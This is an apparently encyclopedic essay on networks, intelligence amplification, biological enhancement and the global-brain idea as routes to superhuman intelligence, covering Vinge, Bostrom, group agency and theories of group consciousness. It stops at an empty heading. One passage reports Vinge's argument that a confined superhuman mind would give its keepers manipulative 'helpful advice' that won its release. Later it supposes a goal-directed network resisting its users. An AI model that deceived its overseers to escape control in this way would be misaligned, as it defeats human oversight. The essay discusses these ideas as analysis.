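# Computer networks, collective intelligence and biological enhancement as routes to superhuman intelligence

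## The routes to superhuman intelligence in Vinge's lists

Superhuman intelligence is performance well beyond that of the most capable individual humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. Most writing about it concerns artificial intelligence (AI) and imagines a program that comes to think better than any person. But a very large group of people with fast communications might also solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. A single person closely connected to a computer might do the same, and medicine or genetics might produce people more intelligent than anyone now living. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, listed these possibilities together in a 1993 conference paper and revised the list for most of the next twenty years.

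### Intelligence and the IQ scale

All these proposals need some account of what there is more of when intelligence goes up. The plainest account is performance: how well a person, a group or a machine does over a wide range of tasks, whatever happens inside. Tests of human intelligence work on the same principle. They have people define words, continue number series, rotate shapes in the mind or repeat digits backwards, and those who do well on one kind of item tend to do well on the rest. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and proposed that a single quantity, the general factor or *g*, contributes to every test. In its simplest form the model writes a person's score on test *i* as

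score*ᵢ* = λ*ᵢ* · *g* + *sᵢ*

Here *g* is the person's standing on the general factor, λ*ᵢ* (the "loading") is how strongly test *i* depends on it, and *sᵢ* is the remainder, which combines skill specific to that test with luck. Psychologists estimate the loadings from the correlations between tests. In a broad set of tests, the general factor usually accounts for about 40 to 50 per cent of the variation between people. It summarises how people differ, but psychologists still disagree about what in the brain produces it, or whether any one thing does.

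An IQ score reflects a person's rank in a population. Test makers give the test to a large sample and set the scale so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. About one person in 44 scores above 130, which is two standard deviations above average, and about one in 740 scores above 145. If scores followed the bell curve even at the extremes, the highest scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. No sample is large enough to check that, and a higher score would not correspond to any living person's rank. IQ is therefore suited to measuring modest gains in individual people's intelligence, but not to measuring the intelligence of networks. The general factor of intelligence has a similar limit, because psychologists derive it from differences among many test-takers and there is only one Internet.

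### Four means in 1993

Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, gives a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first venture into print on the subject. The full argument came ten years later at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored. There Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, named four means by which science might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

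- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks which, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity;
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that one could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent;
- biological science that improves the natural human intellect.

Vinge saw the existence of several possible routes as another reason to be confident that superhuman intelligence would arrive, though he said the first three depend in large part on better computer hardware. He expected it within thirty years, largely because of the trend in hardware, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He still stood by those dates in 2010.

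Vinge used "singularity" to mean the point at which technology creates intelligence greater than human and existing models of the future stop working. Vinge (2005) explained that he borrowed the word from mathematics and physics to describe a place where the rules change profoundly, though nothing has to become infinite there.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, had proposed that people could confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers and still use their results safely. Vinge argued against this by asking the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters. Vinge thought that over several such years the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also led to release.

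Vinge called a mind that is like a human mind but faster "weakly superhuman". A strongly superhuman mind would be of a better kind. He admitted that it was hard to say what such a mind would be like, and asked instead whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He evidently thought it would not, though he allowed that it might if someone first cleverly rewired the dog's mind. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence concerned the weak form, but that the strong form was the better guide to what would follow.

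The dog example appeals to intuition, and it is persuasive only if the step from human to superhuman resembles the step from dog to human. More quotes a companion analogy of Vinge's in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. If you brought Mark Twain forward to 1997, you could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but you could not explain it to a goldfish. The economist Robin Hanson disputed the comparison in an exchange of about 1998. He argued that a creature that has reached the human level of thought could understand higher levels at least in a general way, if slowly. Vinge conceded that he had no decisive argument against this. His intuition still favoured unknowable superhumans, but he increasingly found a more level-headed picture plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman being is not much deeper than a person. A vast organisation of lesser parts underneath makes the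 being superhuman by supplying it with extraordinarily good intuition.

That concession matters for the routes that run through groups and networks, because it means superhuman ability comes from how a system organises its parts, none of which need be a genius. More people and faster links make a group quicker and more knowledgeable, but it is far from obvious whether that is closer to speeding up the dog's mind or to rewiring it.

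### Intelligence amplification

In 1993 Vinge grouped networks and interfaces as intelligence amplification (IA), in contrast to AI. Both of these technologies keep people in the system and add to an intelligence that already exists. He considered every improvement in people's ability to find information and pass it on to be in some sense a gain over natural intelligence. He therefore thought amplification was well under way, mostly through the work of engineers who did not think of it in those terms. As evidence he remarked that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get the maximum score on any written intelligence test. That is likely true, but because such tests have a maximum score, reaching it does not show that the person and workstation together outdo the ablest humans at nearly everything.

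Vinge thought amplification was "a much easier road" to superhumanity than pure AI. He argued that the hardest development problems are already solved in human beings, so building on what people already are ought to be easier than first working out what that is and then making machines that match it. He cited two precedents, which he called conjectural. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that biological life began as an adjunct to a more primitive, crystalline form of life, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that cooperation between organisms is the great driving force in evolution. Both concern new life growing out of old, so they provide little evidence about which of two engineering projects is easier. A more serious weakness is the argument's assumption that whoever builds a thinking machine must first understand the human mind. Developers built the language models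 of the 2020s without that understanding, by training them on huge amounts of text.

Vinge's simpler suggestions included software that would make a team on a local network more effective than its individual members, decision aids that take guidance from the user as well as giving it, and computer access for people away from their desks. He also made more ambitious proposals for direct links to the nervous system. He thought even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only through menus. A connection into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would need a detailed map of the visual system and an enormous web of very precisely placed electrodes. Adding such a channel without displacing any of the brain's existing ones would be far harder. He thought the electrodes might have to be present while the brain was forming,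 so he proposed experiments on animal embryos.

Vinge judged that the Internet was moving fastest of everything on his list and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else." He already saw a "group mind" at work in USENET, the worldwide system of discussion groups. He thought the computer systems of the day would break under their own complexity without the edge this group mind gave to system administrators and support staff. He expected the effect to grow as connectivity, bandwidth, archives and computer speed increased together. Margulis had described the biosphere as a data processor, and Vinge saw the same thing happening again at a million times the speed, with millions of human minds among its parts. An edited version of the paper, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, keeps the judgement that the Internet was progressing fastest but omits the forecast that it might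 lead to the Singularity first. He may have cut the forecast only for length.

### How the list changed

| Route | 1993 | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking machines | "Awake" computers | AI Scenario | Artificial Intelligence |
| Human-computer interfaces | Intimate interfaces | IA Scenario | Intelligence Amplification |
| Networks with their users | Networks that "wake up" | Internet Scenario | Computer Networks plus Humanity |
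| Embedded processors | In passing, not on the list | Digital Gaia Scenario | Digital Gaia |
| Biology | Improved natural intellect | Biomedical Scenario | Not on the list |

The best-known revision is *Signs of the singularity* (Vinge, 2008), an essay in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. It closed a special report, *The Singularity* (2008), to which Zorpette and Horgan also contributed. In the essay, Vinge expected the singularity to come through some combination of five scenarios. The new one was Digital Gaia, in which networked microprocessors embedded in ordinary objects become the superhuman being. He had touched on the idea in 1993, when he remarked that if networks spread into embedded systems everywhere, human artefacts as a whole might seem to have woken suddenly. By 2005 he was listing it as a separate path, called fine-grained distributed systems.

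Vinge changed the definition of the network route as well as its name. In the 1993 version, the network and its users were to "wake up". In the 2008 version, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, people and the machines and data they share have only to become effective enough to count as "a superhuman being". The later definition requires effectiveness rather than an awakening, which makes the claim easier to test in principle. It is also easier to dispute, and Vinge thought this scenario the most likely to leave people arguing about whether the singularity had happened.

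In 2008 Vinge used "intelligence amplification" to mean only interfaces, though the term had previously covered networks as well. His example was a head-up display, which lays information over the wearer's view, supported by Internet search and mathematical modelling. He thought such a device might give its user a kind of synthetic intuition about the surroundings.

Biology's place in the lists was the least settled. It was a separate route in 1993, but in a talk in September 2005 Vinge (2005) put it under intelligence amplification, which bioscience might achieve instead of interface research. In 2008 it was separate again, with drugs for the intellect as the near-term prospect. Vinge (2010) left it out of his notes for a talk at an AI conference in July 2010, perhaps because he thought that biological life, despite its virtues, "doesn't have legs" in this context. In a later interview with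 Marshall, in *time will tell*, Vinge again listed five trajectories, including the biomedical one. He said he expected all of them to mix and kept them apart mainly because it helps discussion.

### Doubts about safety

Many people find amplification more comforting because humans would take part in the change. In 1993 Vinge hoped to show that it was clearly safer, but he could not. One informal reviewer pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution have also made humans treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might turn out more benign than an amplified human one. Even the most egalitarian version, in which the Internet and all of humanity become superhumanly intelligent together, could look like a nightmare.

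In September 2005 Vinge gave arguments for and against amplification. He said it could help researchers keep up as events sped towards a runaway and, with the Internet, could bring very large numbers of thoughtful people to bear on what was happening. He also accepted as valid the evolutionary argument against it, which he credited to his friend Mike Gannis. To reduce the danger, he suggested encouraging public research, since nobody can ban secret military research, and spreading the benefits to as many people as possible.

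By 2010, Vinge's main concern was speed. He did not think extreme amplification would be especially safe if it came abruptly, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded", but a gradual version was also possible. He sounded more positive in the interview with Marshall, saying that people have a lot of potential for moral improvement and that both the amplification and the Internet trajectories looked very attractive to him. The Internet trajectory seemed to him a plausible "soft takeoff", a transition that lasts years. The others might be slow or sudden, depending perhaps on whether they happened during a military arms race.

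## What it would mean for a network to wake up

The phrase "wake up", which Vinge used of networks and their users, comes from animal life. When an animal wakes, it becomes able to do things it could not do asleep, it starts to pursue its own ends, and it starts to have experiences. A network might do any one of these without the others, so "waking up" has three senses:

- capacity, meaning that the network solves problems far better than any person can;
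- agency, meaning that the network has beliefs and goals of its own and acts on them as a unit;
- consciousness, meaning that the network has experiences over and above those of its users.

A stock market has considerable capacity, because its prices draw on what millions of traders know, but it has no goals. A parish council has goals and makes decisions, but it may be no cleverer than its members. The Internet, a large company and a nation state are harder to classify.

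### Capacity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes as follows. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and by Bostrom's definition it must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many general domains. Vinge's weak superhumanity is close to the speed form, and his strong superhumanity is close to the quality form. The network route, if it worked, would produce the collective form.

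E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports a November 2025 talk in which he gave corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because all have capabilities that humans lack on their own. His abstract, in Berkman Klein Center's *How to be the Superintelligence You’ve Been Waiting For* (2025), adds markets. One of his examples in the talk was Kaizen, the Japanese system of continuous improvement in factories. Managers could not teach every line worker everything about making a car, so they taught the most relevant facts about the wider process, and workers who knew those facts were better at improving their own step.

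Weyl is plainly right if the comparison is with one person working alone. A company can design and build an airliner, which nobody could do alone. Bostrom's standard is much higher, and no existing institution can meet it, because the "current cognitive systems" that a system must outperform include today's companies and states. So they disagree partly about the baseline. Weyl also means something different by intelligence. He said after the Harvard talk that whether a system monitors its own functioning and responds to information with an internal logic matters more than whether it completes a task as a human would. A self-correcting bureaucracy could meet Weyl's standard and still solve few hard problems.

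It is still unclear whether institutions far outperform the most capable individuals at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state or a large company can roughly match its most capable member at almost anything, since it can give that member the job. To do much better, it has to divide the work. *Superintelligence 5* points out that the collective form depends on breaking a task into parts that members can do in parallel, and that it has more communication overhead. Some tasks may not break into parts small enough for one person. A team can share out the steps of a long proof, but only after someone has seen which steps would be enough. If that insight is too complex for any one person to grasp, a larger team may not help. Markets and scientific fields sometimes get around this by trial and error, without any participant understanding the whole, but nobody knows how much that approach can achieve.

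Institutions are also slow. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, when someone steals chewing gum from the retailer Target, an employee can react as fast as anyone, but the company's own intelligence went into procedures set months or years before. In another of the guide's examples, a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the Internet ten times faster, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one.

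The Internet and its users together include every company and most of every state, so they have a huge stock of abilities, but very little of it is organised around any one problem. *SRG 4*, another guide in the same series, summarises what Bostrom thought would make networks of people more capable: better communication channels, well-aligned incentives, fewer bureaucratic failures and better ways of pooling information. He counted the Internet as a contender for superintelligence. Weyl's own account gives a reason for doubt. He thinks collective intelligence depends on common knowledge, meaning facts that everyone knows, knows that others know, and so on. Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here and It’s Social* reports his evidence that online platforms erode common knowledge. People badly misjudge how far their political opponents tolerate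 violence, and the errors grow when they guess what others believe about others. Adding links between people can therefore leave a society less able to act together, even if its members are well informed.

### Agency

Christian List and Philip Pettit's 2011 book *Group Agency* sets out conditions for a group agent, which List restates in *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2015). On this account, an agent of any kind has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to use the first to pursue the second. Only the role of these states matters, so they can consist of neurons, circuits or the minutes of a meeting. Even a thermostat might barely qualify, though treating it as an agent explains nothing that its mechanism does not. Shoppers who happen to be in the same supermarket do not qualify as a group agent. Neither do two people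 who carry a piano downstairs together, because each can intend the joint action without the pair having any belief or goal of its own.

The discursive dilemma shows that a group's beliefs can't simply be whatever most of its members believe. Suppose three directors of a company vote on three propositions: the product is dangerous (*p*); if it is dangerous, the company must withdraw it (*p* → *q*); and the company must withdraw it (*q*).

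| | *p* | *p* → *q* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | True | True | True |
| Director B | True | False | False |
| Director C | False | True | False |
| Majority | True | True | False |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority contradicts itself by accepting that the product is dangerous and that a dangerous product must be dropped, yet voting to keep it.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this is no accident of majority voting. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, sets out the result. When propositions are logically connected in this way, no procedure short of dictatorship can meet all of these conditions:

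- it accepts any consistent and complete set of views from each member;
- it always produces consistent and complete group views;
- it gives every member equal weight;
- it settles each proposition only by the members' views on that proposition, and in the same way for all propositions.

A group that wants coherent beliefs has to give something up. It could require a supermajority, which must exceed two thirds when there are three propositions, but then it would often have no view. List and Pettit prefer to drop the last condition. The directors could vote on *p* and on *p* → *q* and derive *q* from the results. The company would then hold that it must withdraw the product, although two of its three directors disagree. When a conclusion requires three premises, a group can reach it even though every member rejects it, because each member doubts a different premise. List and Pettit infer that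 such a group has attitudes of its own, which nobody can simply deduce from its members' attitudes.

Moen objects that members can anticipate this. Director B, who wants to keep the product, can vote against *p* while believing it. The majority then denies that the product is dangerous, so the company is not committed to withdrawing it, as B wanted. The company also now holds a belief that two of its three directors think is false. Moen concludes that group attitudes come from individuals pursuing their own preferences, and that treating the group as an agent hides this. His objection is a good reason to look inside groups before trusting their stated beliefs, but it is weaker against group agency where members vote honestly or do not know how others will vote. List defends group agency by arguing that successful social science, such as the economic theory of the firm, already treats some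 groups as agents, and that people should provisionally accept that the things their best theories refer to exist.

Large companies and states often meet these conditions for agency. They have procedures for deciding what they hold to be true and what they want, and staff who act on the results. List also says that group agents can literally be aware of things, as when the FBI is aware of a piece of evidence. He describes his university as going to sleep in the holidays, when only an emergency will wake it. The Internet fits the conditions much less well, because as a whole it has no procedure for forming a belief or a goal. Some organisations that set its technical standards may be group agents, but its users are closer to the shoppers in the supermarket.

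### Consciousness and the United States

Awareness in List's sense leaves open whether a group feels anything. Philosophers call a being phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. There is presumably something it is like to be a bat and nothing it is like to be a chair. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that materialists, who think experience arises from how matter is organised, should take group consciousness seriously. His argument runs roughly as follows:

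1. Rabbits are conscious.
2. Aliens who behave very much as people do would be conscious too, even with quite different bodies.
3. Such aliens could have bodies in separate pieces, or consist of many smaller animals.
4. Less intelligent aliens of the same kinds would be conscious, as rabbits are.
5. The United States has the kinds of organisation that materialists usually cite to explain why such beings are conscious.
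6. So if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

Two invented species support the argument's steps about aliens. A "supersquid" has a brain spread over a thousand detachable tentacles, which exchange light signals and keep thinking as one animal when they swim apart. "Antheads" look like woolly mammoths, hold conversations and love Shakespeare, but their heads contain ten million insects instead of neurons, and no individual insect understands anything about Shakespeare.

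Schwitzgebel then compares the flow of information in a country with that in a brain. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, for a total of 10¹⁴. The United States had about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in an eye. If one three-hundredth of what those cells receive counts as information from other people, the country also has about 10¹⁴ connections. He accepts that quantity is not enough, since a huge download would not be conscious. But the country also pursues goals, responds to threats, counts its own population and announces its positions to other countries, and he thinks this behavior is at least as coordinated as a hamster's.

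The weakest link is between the aliens and the country. Rabbits seem conscious because their brains resemble human ones, and antheads because they talk and act as people do. The United States has neither resemblance to any close degree. Its spokespeople do make statements for it, but they are people who can already talk. Schwitzgebel's answer would be that materialists need to name the missing feature, and he argues that the obvious candidates fail:

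- The philosopher Andy Clark had argued that consciousness requires fast, precise synchrony between neurons. As a universal rule this would also exclude aliens who thought slowly or in series, however human their behaviour.
- Fred Dretske suggested that the country's representations depend on the minds of others. Schwitzgebel replies that those others are parts of the country, as the insects are parts of an anthead.
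- Daniel Dennett thought the description misleading because nations are built and behave so differently from people. Schwitzgebel replies that one can call a country conscious without assuming that its anger feels like human anger.
- David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing it, that most of the country's cleverness lies within its people and little in the links between them. Schwitzgebel replies that specialised subsystems may do most of the work in human brains too.

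Another way out is an "anti-nesting" rule, which says that no conscious being can have conscious parts. Ned Block offers a counterexample in which tiny conscious creatures gradually replace a person's neurons, each doing the job of the neuron it replaced. The person would behave exactly as before, but the rule implies that they would feel nothing. Kammerer defends a more refined rule in his reply to Schwitzgebel, *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). Schwitzgebel answers in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the refined rule may not exclude existing groups, makes a group's consciousness depend oddly on details inside its members, and looks ad hoc.

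He has continued to work on the underlying issue. *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), a post on his blog, considers three arguments for the widely held view that consciousness could occur in physical systems very different from brains, and finds two of them inadequate. He was never certain that the United States is conscious. The 2014 paper concedes at the end that its argument may only challenge materialists to find a better criterion, or give people reason to distrust grand theories of mind.

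### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives the opposite verdict on groups. On this theory, how conscious a system is depends on how far its parts work as one physical whole, a quantity with the symbol Φ (phi). List uses a simplified definition from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who does not accept the theory. Take a set of on-off switches whose present states determine their next states, and divide it into two parts, A and B. Fix the present state of A, set B at random, and measure how uncertain A's next state is:

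*EI*(B→A) = *H*(next state of A | present state of A)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. *EI*(B→A) is zero if B has no influence on A, and *EI*(A→B) is the same measure in the other direction. The system is easiest to split at the division where the sum of these two values is smallest relative to the size of the smaller part. Φ is the sum at that division.

Suppose the switches form a ring and each copies its left-hand neighbour. If you cut the ring into halves, exactly one switch in each half takes its value from the other half, so each direction contributes 1 bit and Φ is 2 bits. Φ is the same for four switches as for four billion, so making the ring larger does not increase it.

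List cites two main pieces of evidence for the theory. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but apparently produces no experience, which fits the view that the cortex is much more integrated. When researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse, the response is widespread and complex in conscious people, but local or uniform in people who are in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Aaronson objects that a system doing dull arithmetic could have a very high Φ without any sign of intelligence. List replies that his own case against group consciousness requires only that high integration be necessary for consciousness, not that it be sufficient.

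He gives three reasons to expect low integration in groups. Companies and states consist of fairly self-contained units. If some members of a board started acting at random, the others would adjust and the board would stay fairly orderly. And most of the information processing happens within people's heads. He thinks a real group's Φ would be far below a mouse's. This is an estimate, since nobody has a company's complete wiring diagram and Aaronson suspects that computing Φ is intractable for large systems. *What it might be like to be a group agent* replies that groups could in principle be integrated enough to be conscious, though their consciousness would probably be very unlike their members'.

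The theory also has an exclusion rule, under which only the system with the highest Φ is conscious when one integrated system lies inside another. If that system is a person's brain, the company or country around it has no experience, however well organised it is. Schwitzgebel points out that a large enough election, with enough ballot measures and the right organisation, could in principle become more integrated than a voter's brain. Every voter would then lose consciousness, perhaps when a single postal ballot arrived, but would continue to walk, talk and vote.

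Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who has worked with Tononi, has been more open to the idea that the Internet is conscious. In a 2012 interview quoted in Gizmodo's *The Internet Has Feelings Too Maybe*, he said the Internet had a couple of billion computers with a couple of billion transistors each, so it was possible in principle that it felt like something to be the Internet. He said it might be sad one day and happy the next. In a 2013 *Wired* interview quoted in Carvalho (2014), he noted that computers on the Internet exchange packets of data and have no permanent connections like those in a brain. Even so, on his version of panpsychism, the view that consciousness is very widespread in nature, "it feels like something to be the internet". Nautilus' *What Counts as Consciousness* calls the idea speculative.

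It fits awkwardly with his work with Tononi. In *Consciousness* (2014), the two argue that groups of people are not conscious and that digital computers would experience next to nothing, even while faithfully simulating a human brain. If the Internet includes its users, as in Vinge's scenario, the exclusion rule counts against its being conscious. Without them, it is mostly digital computers, which on their view would experience next to nothing.

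Researchers still disagree about whether integrated information theory is scientific. In 2025 a large group of critics argued in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* that it is not. Tononi and colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, and *Integrated information theory* (2026) cites both papers.

### How a functionalist would judge

Functionalists think a state is mental because of what it does, so a group with the right organisation could have a mind. Which groups qualify depends on what kind of organisation a mind requires. List reviews the main candidates, including two biological ones that most functionalists would reject.

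| Consciousness goes with | Verdict on groups | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any agency or cognition | Group agents are conscious | So are simple robots, perhaps thermostats |
| Agency or cognition above some level of complexity | Some groups are conscious | Any threshold looks arbitrary |
| Representing one's own mental states | A group could be conscious | Many animals probably could not |
| A living brain like a mammal's | Groups are not conscious | Brains in a coma would qualify |
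| Synchronised activity in such a brain | Groups are not conscious | Seizures are synchronised but unconscious |
| Any information processing | Groups are conscious | It leaves the unity of experience unexplained |
| A global workspace | A group that has one is conscious | It may explain access to information without explaining experience |

The last of these, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed, is probably the most useful for comparing real groups. A global workspace is a central exchange of limited capacity through which specialised processes send information to the whole system. A company's senior management and a country's main news programmes do something like this. The Internet makes far more information available but has no single place where a few items compete for everyone's attention, so a functionalist of this kind should rate it below a well-run company. Koch's judgement,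 which started from the number of transistors, was the reverse.

Consciousness would matter morally even if it didn't change what a group can do. List thinks companies should answer for their actions but should not have the same rights as people, because they feel little or nothing. *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement* disputes the link between consciousness and well-being, arguing that philosophers should not accept the usual consciousness requirement as they now formulate it.

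### The sense Vinge's scenario needs

Vinge's network scenario needs only capacity, not the other two. His 2008 definition requires only that the system be effective, and his singularity depends on what such a system can do. If the Internet and its users could invent things no person could invent or understand, existing models of the future would fail whether or not the system felt anything.

A network's agency affects who controls it. If it had great capacity but no goals of its own, people would decide what to use it for, which could still be dangerous if they were fighting each other. A network with its own goals might resist the people using it. Vinge's words "entity" and "being" suggest he had some kind of unity in mind, but a network does not need unity to be effective.

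### The argument from the number of units

One argument for a waking network is that enough units with good enough links must produce a new mind. The complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress and his co-author Barczys gave a version in 1995, which Heylighen, in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, describes. Set out in steps, with the last one supplied, it is:

1. Complex systems tend to jump to a new level of organisation once they have a large enough number of parts and fast, intense enough communication between them.
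2. The brain, with about 10 billion neurons, is such a system.
3. Humanity is approaching 10 billion people, and the Internet and teleconferencing provide the communication.
4. So a new level of organisation will emerge from humanity.
5. That new level will be a mind.

Heylighen calls the comparison of neurons with people a "coarse analogy". He points out that the consensus figure for the brain is nearer 100 billion neurons, far more than the world's population. A defender could narrow the gap by restricting the comparison to the cortex, which has only about 16 billion. A more serious problem is that no particular number of neurons seems to matter for consciousness. Mice have fewer than 100 million neurons and are probably conscious, while the cerebellum has tens of billions and apparently contributes no experience.

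Heylighen's more serious objection is that the argument never explains how or why a new level would emerge. Such jumps do happen in nature, as when water freezes, but the result depends on what the parts do and how they connect. Neurons in a brain share the same genes and depend on the survival of one body, whereas people have their own plans, and many would rather benefit from a cooperative system than contribute to it. A new level of organisation also need not be a mind in any of the three senses. For example, a traffic jam is a pattern that no driver intends, but it is less capable than the drivers in it.

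In a more careful version, Bostrom asks whether the Internet could go beyond being the backbone of a loose collective superintelligence and become "a virtual skull housing an emerging unified super-intellect". He does not expect this to happen by chance. He finds it more plausible that many people spend years improving search, data formats and software agents, until the web has everything needed for explosive growth "save for one crucial ingredient". Once someone adds it, the system could "blaze up with superintelligence".

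Bostrom does not say what the ingredient is, and the number of computers matters only as a source of computing power. If the ingredient is a sufficiently good program, this is the AI route with the Internet as its hardware. People would have built the network, but the mind running on it would not be made up of people, whereas in Vinge's scenario it is.

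## The global brain idea from Spencer and Wells to Russell and Heylighen

The idea that humanity could form a single thinking system is older than computers. It is now called the global brain, meaning the network of all people, computers and communication links, seen as one system that processes information and learns. Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, divides the idea's history into three strands. Organicism treats society as a living thing, encyclopedism aims at a universal store of knowledge, and emergentism expects a higher consciousness to arise from humanity as a whole. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others.

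### Society as an organism

The comparison between a society and a living organism goes back at least to Aristotle, but the British philosopher Herbert Spencer worked it out most fully, in *The Principles of Sociology* (1876–96). He argued that a society, like an animal, becomes more complex as it grows and develops specialised parts that depend on one another. If miners stop work, ironworkers must stop too, much as the heart stops soon after the lungs. Societies and animals also outlast their parts, so a manufacturing town can make the same product for a century, even though every original master and worker has died and been replaced.

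Although the members of a society do not touch as the cells of a body do, Spencer argued that language carries signals between people as nerves carry them between organs. But he thought the comparison failed for feeling. In a higher animal, some cells specialise in feeling and the rest feel nothing. People move about, and even those who do mechanical work need feelings to do it properly, so no class can take over feeling for everyone else. Spencer concluded that society has "no social sensorium", or central seat of consciousness, and therefore exists for its members rather than the other way round.

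Heylighen thinks Spencer missed the brain-like side of society because he had no concept of a global information network. That seems only half right. Spencer's reasoning rested on each person's capacity to feel rather than on a shortage of communication, and people with smartphones feel as much as people without them.

His claim about dependence is easier to attack. He thought the parts of a society depend on each other as strictly as the organs of a body do. But a heart depends on one particular pair of lungs, while a steelworks can buy ore from another country, and a region can secede and do well.

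Two later writers extended the comparison to the whole planet. The French systems theorist Joël de Rosnay proposed a "macroscope", a way of studying large wholes as one studies small parts with a microscope, and used it to trace flows of matter, energy and information around the world. He later called the planetary organism the cybiont. The biologist Gregory Stock called his version Metaman in a 1993 book of that name, and compared the spread of railways and communication networks with the growth of arteries and nerves. Principia Cybernetica Web's *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism* describes the book as optimistic, with many statistics on economic and technological progress. Such statistics show that the world has become more connected, but growing trade could explain them even if the planet is not an organism.

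The systems theorist James Grier Miller had compared societies with organisms more systematically, using a list of functions that every living system must perform. Mines take in material for society, refineries convert it and transport networks distribute it. But Miller also applied his list to organs and communities, which Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, would not call organisms. A good match with the list therefore cannot show that society is an organism. Heylighen's forecast of a global consensus about values and standards in the coming decades is easier to check. Technical standards have largely converged, as with shipping containers and Internet protocols, but governments and publics still hold sharply different values on free speech, religion and women's rights.

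### A universal store of knowledge

Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert tried to gather all useful knowledge into their *Encyclopédie* (1751–72). By the end of the nineteenth century there was too much knowledge for any one publication to hold. Paul Otlet, a Belgian who founded what is now information science, designed a system of documents joined by links. In 1935 he imagined machinery that would register everything in the universe as it happened, so that anyone could sit in an armchair and read a chosen passage on a personal screen.

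The novelist H. G. Wells proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia in lectures of 1936 and 1937, collected in *World Brain* (1938). Rather than write new articles, a standing editorial organisation would select and compare the best existing statements in every field, with the approval of leading authorities, and keep revising them. Universities and research institutes everywhere would supply it with material, and schools and newspapers would draw on it. Wells had seen the statesmen of 1919 ignore most of what scholars knew when they settled the peace, and he wanted to close this gap between scholarship and political decisions.

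Wells claimed that this encyclopaedia would be a way to world peace because shared knowledge would dissolve conflict into unity. Wikipedia, which began in 2001, comes close to the store of knowledge he described, though volunteers run it instead of appointed experts. Wars have continued, and people who can look up the same facts still fight over land, power and religion. Wells also made the more cautious claim that humanity cannot solve its problems without such a store, even if the store alone solves none of them. Nothing since 1938 refutes that, but on this view the encyclopaedia is a tool that people use, and Heylighen agrees that Wikipedia is still far from an active, autonomous brain.

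The engineers who developed linked documents mostly had smaller aims. Vannevar Bush proposed the "memex" in 1945 to extend one person's memory. Douglas Engelbart, who built the first working hypertext in the 1960s, wanted to augment the intellect of individuals first and then of organisations. Tim Berners-Lee's World Wide Web of 1991 did link documents across the world, but by giving up the central editing that Wells thought essential.

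### A higher consciousness

The French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin held that evolution makes living things both more complex and more conscious as their parts become more connected. He thought the noosphere, a layer of thought and communication around the planet, would follow the biosphere and unite human minds in a kind of super-consciousness. Principia Cybernetica Web credits the word "noosphere" to the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky, though Teilhard and his friend Édouard Le Roy have at least as good a claim to it. The Vatican suppressed Teilhard's views, and his main works came out only after his death in 1955.

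Teilhard's law would fail if a system could gain connections without gaining consciousness, and the cerebellum looks like such a system. The noosphere is harder to test, because he named no sign that would show the union had happened. He was more definite in 1947, when he wrote that it was becoming a little more impossible every day to act or think except collectively. Almost eighty years later, people share markets and news, but Weyl has evidence that political opponents badly misjudge one another, which does not look much like collective thought.

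Peter Russell, a British physicist interested in Eastern religions, coined the phrase "global brain" in a 1982 book. He used Miller's list to argue that global society resembles an organism, but he expected meditation, more than computers, to make people cooperate more closely. If he was right, cooperation should improve as more people meditate. Meditation has become much more common in Western countries since 1982, with no obvious effect on how nations or parties get on. Russell could reply that too few people meditate, but that reply is worth little unless he says how many would be enough. Mayer-Kress did give a threshold for his own count of people.

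### Turchin's metasystem transition

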